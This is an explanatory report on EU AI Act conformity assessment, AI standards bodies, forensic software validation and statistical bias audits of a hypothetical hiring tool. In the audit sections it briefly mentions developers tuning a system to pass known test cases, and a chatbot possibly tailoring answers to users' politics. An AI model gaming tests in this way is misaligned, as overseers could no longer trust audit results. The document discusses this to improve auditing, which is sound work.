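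Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the postponement when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly because people would wait longer for the Act's protections. The delay rewards standards bodies and governments for missing their deadlines, and it harms job applicants whom a hiring tool treats unfairly. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws still cover these applicants, but those laws do not require vendors to prepare evidence before selling a product.

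The lack of assessors is a good reason to delay the rules for biometric systems and medical devices. Recruitment tools need no outside assessor, so the case for delaying their rules rests on the missing standards and guidance instead. The EU could have started the simpler duties, such as keeping logs and writing instructions, on time and postponed only those that depend on numerical thresholds.

### Should providers assess their own systems?

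The first argument for self-assessment is cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the Commission estimates the additional compliance cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is a forecast, because no provider has yet had to complete the procedure.

The burden depends on how many customers share the cost. A vendor that sells its tool to 100 employers could recover the cost by charging each of them between €239 and €404, while a hospital that built its own tool would have to bear the whole amount. These figures are also not enough to decide whether an outsider should do the assessment, because a provider has to test its system, write the documentation and run a quality management system under either procedure. The relevant figure is the extra cost of using a notified body, including the provider's time and any delay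 to the launch.

If a notified body had to assess every recruitment, education and credit-scoring system, delay might matter more than fees. Providers would compete with biometric companies and device makers for the few assessors, and perhaps have to wait again after each substantial modification. This could keep an unfair tool in use while the provider waited for approval of the fix.

Providers also know their own systems best, which is a good reason to make them do the tests and write the documentation, as both procedures do. It is a weaker reason to forgo an outside check, because the notified body starts from the provider's documentation and can see its data.

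The main argument for outside assessment is that the vendor makes every important decision and has a financial interest in each. It decides whether the tool is high-risk, which tests to run, what result is good enough, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether a later change is substantial. Even an honest company will tend to decide close cases in its own favour when a launch date depends on them. The absence of harmonised standards also matters because they could reduce this freedom.

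There is no direct evidence on how well internal control works under the Act, because the duties have not yet begun. The limited evidence from elsewhere is not encouraging. The same Canadian official gave contradictory answers about an unemployment insurance model, and the provider's document for the chatbot that Paul and Nandy tested revealed none of its eight problems. Assessment by outsiders has weaknesses too. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the product and the company but not how recruiters use the tool in their daily work.

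The risk of a later inspection is supposed to keep self-assessment honest. Suppose a country has 2,000 self-assessed systems and its authority can examine 50 files a year, chosen at random. The chance that it examines a particular file in a given year is 2.5%. Over the ten years for which the vendor must keep the file, the chance of at least one examination is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^10 ≈ 22%

With 200 examinations a year, the chance would be 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the authorities' staffing matters as much as the wording of the procedure. An authority that acted only on complaints would do worse with hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

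For now, internal control is probably the right choice for most Annex III systems, because requiring outside assessors who do not yet exist would either stop sales or lead to hurried approvals. Once there are enough assessors, the case for requiring them will be stronger, especially for widely sold tools that affect people's jobs or credit, because the fee per customer would be small and one error could affect thousands of people. The Commission could then require notified bodies for any of the seven self-assessed areas through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under Article 43, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control has worked, it will need authorities to inspect a random sample of files, including those of companies that have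 drawn no complaints.

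## What does meeting a standard or holding a certificate prove?

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool assesses its own product, so it also decides what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the EU AI Act. A technical standard can leave less of that decision to the vendor by specifying a test for accuracy.

### Turning "appropriate" into a test

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements in broad terms and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission explained this division in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

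The EU has not yet published a standard for accuracy under the AI Act. An invented clause for CV-ranking tools might read as follows:

- Two experienced recruiters independently judge at least 1,000 CVs from the sector in which the provider will sell the tool.
- The provider runs the tool on the same CVs.
- The tool must place at least 80% of the applicants whom both recruiters found suitable in the top half of its ranking, for women and men separately.

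Two laboratories that applied this clause to the same tool should get similar results. But people had to choose the 80% and decide that recruiters' opinions are a good measure of suitability. If both recruiters are prejudiced against people with career breaks, a tool that copies the prejudice will pass.

The Commission reviews finished standards against a checklist that it agreed with the standards bodies. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible and objectively verifiable tests, and avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria are hard to satisfy together, because setting any figure for "appropriate" accuracy means interpreting the law. A committee could avoid this by telling each provider to set and justify its own figure, but then the provider would again be deciding what accuracy is appropriate.

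In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission asks the standards bodies to draft a standard. They open the draft to public comment and put it to a vote of their national members. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard has no special legal effect until that reference is published. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity.

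Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (2024 wording, ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Meeting the invented accuracy clause would therefore not give a provider the presumption for cybersecurity.

The presumption mainly changes what the vendor and the inspector each have to show. Suppose an inspector doubts that the CV tool is accurate enough. Without a harmonised standard, the vendor must defend its choice of test, data and threshold. With a standard, the vendor can show that the tool passed the prescribed test, and the inspector must then show why it still falls short. A vendor may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty. A voluntary standard can therefore set the level that most of the market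 aims for.

If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a published standard does not meet the legal requirements, it can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act

Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write the AI standards together. According to Digital Policy Alert, they adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal.

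EN 18286 sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and applies to AI providers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. For the CV vendor, that could mean recording who approved each new scoring model.

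The standard also touches on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A company needs procedures for all of these, but a procedure for checking data does not prove that the data are good enough. Announcements can obscure this difference. On 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the UK's national standards body, BSI, promised "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard gave no such presumption at that point, because its reference had not yet appeared in the Official Journal. It also addresses only one of the Act's many duties.

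The planned standards still missing concern the product more directly. The table draws on topic lists from CEN-CENELEC and the Longterm Wiki, which summarises a Commission page from March 2026. The last column gives examples of questions the standards could settle.

| Missing standard | Article | Open question for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which remaining risks are acceptable? |
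| Data governance | 10 | How many CVs from each group must the test data contain? |
| Logging | 12 | Which events must the tool record? |
| Transparency | 13 | Which limitations must the instructions mention? |
| Human oversight | 14 | How does a provider test whether recruiters can overrule the tool? |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Which tests must the tool pass, and with what results? |
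| Conformity assessment | 43 | What must an assessor check, and how thoroughly? |

A vendor can therefore already show in a recognised way that it is organised to make a compliant tool, but not that it has made one.

### A certified company with a failing tool

Many vendors hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act because it differs fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and its overall objective. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, so losing a big customer is a risk. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, which a company could neglect while managing the risks to its own objectives well.

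The larger limitation of ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to EN 18286, since both standards describe an organisation. Suppose the CV vendor has 40 products and a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the certifier reviewed the company's policies and the files of five products chosen at random. The chance that it reviewed the CV tool's file was 12.5%.

Suppose the certifier did look at the file and found a test plan that a manager had approved before testing began. The plan called for comparisons by sex and ethnic group, the results met the vendor's thresholds, and the right person signed the release. The certifier correctly recorded that staff had followed the procedure.

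The hospital then uses the tool on 400 applicants for nursing posts:

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long career break | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Long career break | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The impact ratio for people with career breaks is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, half the hospital's 0.8 threshold for an investigation. The test plan left out career breaks. The certifier's job was to check whether the company had a reasonable procedure and followed it, not to rank nurses' CVs.

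The certificate still has some value. When the hospital reports the problem, a company with a working management system should have somebody responsible for complaints, a record of the version that produced the rankings, and a way to warn other customers. A product test does not check for any of these, and its results can be outdated after the next update. But a buyer who wants to know whether this version works for nurses needs a test report that includes the version tested, a description of the CVs and the results for each group. The buyer should also check the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one office or product line.

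### When an audit meets the standard but misses its purpose

A standard for testing a product can also give false comfort if its clauses are vague. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied this problem in software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. A sample from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and the software helps a laboratory judge whether a suspect is one of them. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

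likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the result if the suspect did not

A ratio far above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio far below 1 counts against it. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say laboratories worldwide have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in casework. ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. One purpose is to find the kinds of sample for which the software is reliable enough, so that the laboratory doesn't use it on others. In two US federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded results from evidence because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established.

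Jin and colleagues compared five public test reports on STRmix, from four laboratories and written between 2016 and 2024, with every requirement in the standard. When they read ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible, all five reports complied. But they found that the reports fell short of the standard's stated aims at every stage, from choosing what to test to writing up the results.

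None of the four laboratories used the errors it observed to rule out any kind of sample. One report called false positives "not a failure of STRmix", and another advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories decided to report middling likelihood ratios as inconclusive, but a very high ratio for an innocent person could still reach court.

The tests also left out much of the human part of the work. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can spoil the result. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which no analyst has in a real case. The New York report also stated that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts do.

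Jin and colleagues trace many of these gaps to the standard's wording. The last column of the table gives illustrative alternatives.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What a laboratory can do and still comply | A clause that would be easier to test |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report the results and call them "high" or "as expected" | Set maximum error rates before testing |
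| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Change the number and see whether the ratio rises or falls | Have the laboratory's own analysts estimate the number, and measure the errors that follow |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test precision on a single four-person sample | Test a stated minimum number of samples of each type |
| Determine "limitations", a word the standard does not define | Tell analysts to be careful | List the sample types on which analysts may not use the software |

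The word "sufficient" can obscure how few samples were tested. For two of its main tests, one laboratory used 17 five-person mixtures and another used 40. Even if the software had made no errors, its true error rate could be up to about 16% in the first laboratory and 7% in the second, by the same calculation used for the hospital's 60 clean files.

Five reports are a small sample, given that around 90 US laboratories use STRmix, but they were the only ones in the public repository. They resemble one another, partly because laboratories use a template from the software's developers. Three were written before the standard existed, and only the Maryland State Police, in its 2024 report, claimed compliance with it. Official assessors might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, which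 gives them detailed knowledge and a professional stake in the dispute.

The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard's wording permits, but weak evidence of how often laboratories take advantage of it. The Maryland report is the most informative because its authors had the standard available when they wrote it. The laboratory deliberately tested mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are difficult to analyse. But it gave the software the true number of contributors, described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected, and set no limits on the kinds of sample it would analyse.

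A claim of compliance can still influence a court's decision. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting the software's results. A judge who has no time to read 60 pages of test results may reasonably rely on a standard, so a standard with little substance can do harm.

More precise clauses would help, but they can lead laboratories to focus on the wrong thing. A rule requiring 60 mixtures of each type, for example, might lead them to test 60 easy ones. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work, and the intermediate steps, such as writing down the range of samples a laboratory intends to analyse. They also recommend involving people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers in the case of ASB 018, because users tend to want flexibility.

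### Who writes the AI standards?

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the standards for the AI Act. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the European Commission had let this work go ahead without enough openness or accountability. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, although its standards would have legal effect and touch on fundamental rights. It asked the Commission to

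- publish the experts' affiliations
- make consultants disclose their clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests on the committee

The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the court had not decided whether this also applies to minutes and lists of participants.

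The Commission replied that it supervises the work before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they explain the law but do not vote or draft. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also said it did not know who the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one.

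CEN and CENELEC pointed to their rules, under which working documents should stay within the organisations involved. Under their code of conduct, participants should also not reveal who said what, or who the speakers work for, without consent. The two bodies added that anyone can comment on a finished draft, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

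On the question of dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance because the Commission gave no response rate, an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and outsiders can't access the platform that holds the results. A count of experts also doesn't show who has time to write the text. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while the Commission acknowledged that cost and slow procedures make it hard for civil society groups to take part.

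Public money reduces the imbalance somewhat. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. A small-business group leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she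 encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made non-binding suggestions for how to do so. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that the committee is balanced or that its standards are good.

### Expertise and questions of rights

The Commission has a strong argument for involving industry. Engineers who build ranking tools know which tests give stable results, what data exist and how developers could game a measure. Without them, a committee might write clauses that nobody can apply. The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI providers. That is a fair objection to excluding people but not to requiring disclosure, since a committee can include an engineer who works for a hiring software company and still publish the engineer's employer.

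Publishing full minutes is harder to justify, since experts may speak less frankly and companies may share less about their products. Publishing a list of members, their employers and consultants' clients would have few drawbacks and would let outsiders check the claim of dominance. The committee could also publish its reasons for each important threshold without attributing remarks to anyone.

The objection about rights would remain even if every name were public. The European Commission (2025) accepted in an earlier reply to Corporate Europe Observatory that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", and said it had asked the standards bodies to gather expertise on rights. But experts on rights can't settle every disagreement either. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool shortlists 250 of the men. A minimum impact ratio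 of 0.8 would require it to shortlist at least 200 women, and a ratio of 0.9 at least 225. An engineer can work out how precisely a test measures the ratio, but has no special authority to decide whether the additional 25 women should be shortlisted.

The committee could define the measure, the data and the sample size, and leave elected lawmakers or the Commission to set the minimum after a public consultation. The Commission could do so through common specifications, which it can already adopt itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

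## How is a technical audit of an AI system done?

In a technical audit, the auditor tests the AI system itself. Until the EU publishes its standards for data and accuracy, an auditor examining the hospital's CV-ranking tool has to agree on most of the tests and pass marks with the client.

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out much of the method in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launching a system. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Artifacts are the documents that a project produces, such as descriptions of its data and models. The table divides the work into slightly smaller steps.

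| Stage | What the auditor does for the CV tool | Nearest stage in the 2020 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chooses the version, the type of vacancy and the parts of the system to test | Scoping |
| Criteria | Writes down the measures and pass marks before seeing results | Scoping |
| Access | Agrees which software, records and staff to examine | Mapping |
| Data | Obtains a year of applications, with applicants' sex and ethnic group where known | Artifact collection |
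| Tests | Compares groups, tries unusual CVs and watches recruiters at work | Testing |
| Judgement | Compares the results with the pass marks | Reflection |
| Report | Records what was tested, how, and what failed | Reflection |
| Follow-up | Checks the vendor's repairs | Reflection, which includes a repair plan |

Auditors don't have time to test everything. Raji and colleagues borrowed a method from aerospace called failure modes and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a system could fail, rates how likely and how serious each failure is, and tests the worst ones first. They applied it to two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, which could exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people. The remedies included more varied training data and letting customers choose whether to use the feature. The other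 client wanted software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could end in a child's death. In this case, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project. Because both clients are invented, the paper explains the method but doesn't show that it finds more faults than ordinary testing.

Raji and colleagues judged systems against the company's own AI principles but did not specify how close two groups' results must be. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Outside researchers and journalists were already auditing systems after launch. Later rules, such as New York City's rules for hiring tools, prescribe the calculations and require employers to publish a summary of the results.

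### What can the auditor see?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access, which an auditor can combine.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries only | Submit invented CVs and compare the scores | Why a score changed, and faults that no test CV triggers |
| Grey-box: some internal information | Also see, for example, the probabilities behind an output | The rest of the model |
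| White-box: the whole model | Trace what drives a score, search for failures automatically, and retrain the model to look for dormant abilities | Where the data came from and how recruiters use the scores |
| Outside-the-box: documents, data and development records | Examine the training data, design decisions and earlier test results | How the model treats a new CV |

Suppose the auditor sends the CV tool 200 pairs of CVs, identical except that one in each pair has a three-year career break. The break lowers the average score by 9 points out of 100. This is strong evidence that the tool marks down career breaks, but it doesn't show why. With access to the model, the auditor might find that it relies heavily on the date of the last job, an input the vendor could remove. The vendor's records might show that developers trained the tool on hospitals' past hiring decisions, so retraining it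 on the same data could bring the problem back. And if recruiters say they never open a CV with a score below 60, the auditor can work out how many applicants those 9 points exclude.

Casper and colleagues argue that testing an AI system only with queries can mislead auditors. Nobody can try every possible input, so queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that there isn't one. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system to pass them. Access to a model's internals can sometimes give better evidence. They give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a second program can't predict from the chatbot's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. They concede that methods for reading a model's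 internals are imperfect.

The paper's argument rests on existing research, much of it on attacking and interpreting models. It includes no experiment in which several teams audited the same system with different access, so it can't show how many more faults each kind of access would reveal. For a hiring tool, an auditor may well learn more from the training records and a day with the recruiters than from the model's parameters.

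*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that for an audit to be informative, the auditor must at least be able to query the system. The auditor can then try new inputs instead of relying on the company's records, and can use the same approach on any kind of model. The paper also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the company gives the auditor the version its customers use, so the auditor should run some of the same CVs through the hospital's own copy.

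Companies worry that auditors with deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Confidentiality clauses, which are standard in financial audits, would cover what the auditors learn.

### Calculating the impact ratio

A bias audit needs less access than most technical audits, because the auditor can do the basic calculation from a list of applicants and outcomes. New York City prescribes the formulas for hiring tools in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection:

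selection rate = people in a group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Two hospitals use the same tool. The larger has 700 applicants and the smaller has 150, but the selection rates are identical.

| | Larger hospital | Smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Men who advance | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
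| Women who advance | 66 of 300 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| *z* | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if men and women had equal chances | About 2% | About 30% |
| True ratios compatible with the data (95% confidence) | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 1.34 |

Both ratios are below 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below that level is a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group.

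The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so the auditor also needs a two-proportion test. This compares the gap between the rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/number of men + 1/number of women)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for everyone together. At the larger hospital it is 186/700, or 0.266, so the denominator is 0.034 and *z* is 0.08/0.034, or about 2.4. Auditors conventionally treat a value above 1.96 as statistically significant.

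At the larger hospital, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, so the auditor should look for the cause. The tool may be marking women down, or more women may have applied for the most competitive posts. The data are compatible with long-run ratios up to 0.95, so they don't establish that the tool's ratio is below 0.8.

The smaller hospital's data are compatible both with a tool that advances women at less than half the men's rate and with one that favours women. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the tool treats men and women equally. The auditor should say that the sample is too small to tell, then collect more data or test the tool with matched pairs of CVs.

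Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. If 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women advance, *z* is about 4.9, although the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.97. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, the test result and the number of people together.

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides who advances. For these, New York replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a disparity if recruiters look only at the top of the list. If 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the top 40 are 32 men and 8 women, and the employer interviews only those 40, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

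### Missing data, pooled employers and small groups

Employers usually ask applicants to volunteer their sex and ethnic group. DirectEmployers (2026) advises US federal contractors to keep asking and to store the answers separately from the applications. Some applicants decline. DCWP leaves applicants whose category is unknown out of the calculation but requires the auditor to report how many there are.

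Leaving out applicants who didn't state their sex can change the result. Suppose another 100 people applied to the larger hospital without stating their sex, and 30 of them advanced. If those 30 were all men and the 70 rejected were all women, the ratio for women would be 0.51. If it were the other way round, women would have the higher selection rate. Both extremes are unlikely, but the auditor can calculate them in a few minutes to show how much the conclusion depends on the people who didn't answer.

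A vendor can also combine data from several employers, which gives larger samples. Under New York's rule, an employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a problem that exists at every employer in the pool:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70, for women |
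| Bank | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75, for women |
| Together | 130 of 500 (26%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | 0.84, for men |

Women do worse at both employers but better in the combined figures, because most of them applied to the hospital, which advances a larger share of its applicants. The auditor should calculate the ratio for each employer before combining the figures.

If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, New York accepts test data as long as the published summary explains where it came from. Invented CVs can help show how a tool reacts to a particular change, but the resulting ratio depends on the choice of invented applicants.

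New York also requires ratios for combinations of sex and ethnic group, which can reveal disparities that the separate ratios miss. For example, a tool might advance 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of candidates in each group. The ratios for sex and ethnic group would both be 1.0, even though white women and Black men advance half as often as white men and Black women.

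Dividing applicants this way soon produces very small groups. In one of DCWP's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, giving an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. The example has 14 combined groups, and comparing 13 of them with the group that has the highest selection rate gives many chances for a false alarm. If the tests were independent, about half of all unbiased tools would show at least one significant difference at the 5% level.

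The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, with a written justification. But the reliability of a group's results depends on the number of people in it, not on its share of the data. In the same example, which has 2,571 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 32. In another of DCWP's examples, with only 168 applicants, groups of four are included because they are above the 2% limit.

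### Choosing the pass mark and the cut-off

DCWP's audit provisions set no pass mark, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 can complete the audit just as one with a ratio of 0.95 can. An auditor may instead apply the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8, but tools with ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 differ very little even though they fall on opposite sides of it.

The ratio also depends on how many people the hospital selects. Suppose men's and women's scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but women average 0.3 standard deviations lower. With a cut-off that 80% of men pass, the ratio for women is 0.88. With a cut-off that only 5% of men pass, it is 0.52. The same scores would therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule when the hospital has many vacancies and fail it when there are few. The auditor should test the cut-off the hospital uses and several others it might use later.

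The rule of thumb is losing its official backing in the United States. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The dispute is about disparate impact, where a practice excludes one group more than another even if nobody intended to discriminate. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions support disparate-impact claims.

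OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding its own interpretive parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

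New York's formulas are in the city's own rule, so this would not change them. But the rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report, so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

### What a passing ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not show whether a tool is valid, meaning that it measures what the job requires. A lottery would advance men and women at nearly equal rates in a large enough pool, but it would be useless for choosing nurses. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes validity as the test that civil rights law applies to any screening device. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision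 Tools*, one commenter objected that an audit based only on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. A gap could also come from a genuine job requirement, such as a nursing licence.

To test validity, the auditor can compare the scores of nurses whom the hospital hired with their supervisors' ratings a year later. The hospital has no such ratings for the people it rejected, so the comparison covers mostly high scorers and can make a useful tool look weaker than it is. Supervisors may also share the prejudices that the audit is meant to find. The auditor can also list the skills that the job requires and check whether the tool gives higher scores for them. The Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can show that a selection method is related to the job, so if the EEOC withdrew them, employers would lose that guidance as well as the four-fifths rule of thumb.

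The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. If the hospital advertises a job where few women will see it and gets 400 male and 40 female applicants, a tool that advances 30% of each group has a ratio of 1. The auditor can compare the share of women among applicants with their share among qualified nurses in the area, although any gap may have nothing to do with the tool.

A test of the tool's output also does not cover what recruiters do with it. They might accept low-scoring men they find promising but apply the score strictly to women. To detect this, the auditor has to calculate the ratio twice, once from the tool's recommendations and once from the final decisions.

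### Testing the whole system

The fault may also lie in how two pieces of software work together, even if each works properly on its own. For example, applicants might upload their CVs as PDF files, and the program that extracts the text might drop the right-hand column, where many nurses list their qualifications. The scoring model would then rank good nurses low because it never receives that information, and testing the model on clean text would not reveal the fault.

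The review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers audits that look for this kind of problem. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 documents, about a third of which were duplicates. After screening, 58 remained, including 20 on healthcare and 7 on hiring.

The review distinguishes three places where faults can arise. They can arise between a system's own components, such as the text extractor and the scoring model, or between the system and its surroundings, including recruiters and their workload. They can also arise between separate AI systems, as when a vendor builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model and that company changes the model. Audits of such linked systems usually examined the underlying model or the finished product, and providers and their customers rarely worked together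 to trace a problem from one to the other.

Of the 58 documents, 38 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. The documents assessed 33 different qualities, most often technical performance. Only six assessed whether the parts were compatible, five assessed whether they were complete, and four assessed whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions.

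Lack of access can limit a technical audit. Only a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors, although vendors often hold the evidence. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they couldn't get access to other tools. The drug company AstraZeneca relied on partners for data and models, which restricted what auditors could examine. By contrast, a joint inspection programme for medical devices gives regulators full access to the systems they audit, which suggests that trade secrets don't have to prevent access.

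The review covers published work in English, mainly from academic databases, and its search ended two years ago. Most commercial audits stay private, so they may be better or worse than these figures suggest. For the hospital, a basic test of the whole system would be cheap. The auditor could submit 50 CVs in the formats applicants use, follow each one from upload to the recruiter's decision, and compare the result with an expert's reading of the original CV.

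### The report and the follow-up

A usable judgement is specific enough to check. For example, an auditor might write, "Version 4.2 failed the agreed criterion for nursing vacancies in 2028. Women advanced at 0.73 times the men's rate, against a minimum of 0.8. We did not test the effect of disability." "The tool is fair" is too broad to check. The report should also describe the data, the exclusions and the auditor's access, since Casper and colleagues point out that readers can't interpret the results without knowing the access and methods. New York's required public summary covers the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios and the unknown cases, but not the tool's validity.

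Raji and colleagues recommend keeping a fuller file, modelled on those of medical device makers, so that someone could later reconstruct the important decisions. In their audit, auditors and engineers also write a repair plan together. For the CV tool, the plan might give the vendor 60 days to reduce the effect of career breaks. The auditor should then test the repair with new pairs of CVs, because the vendor could have tuned the tool to the old ones. The auditor should also recalculate the ratios for men and women in case the repair has made them worse.

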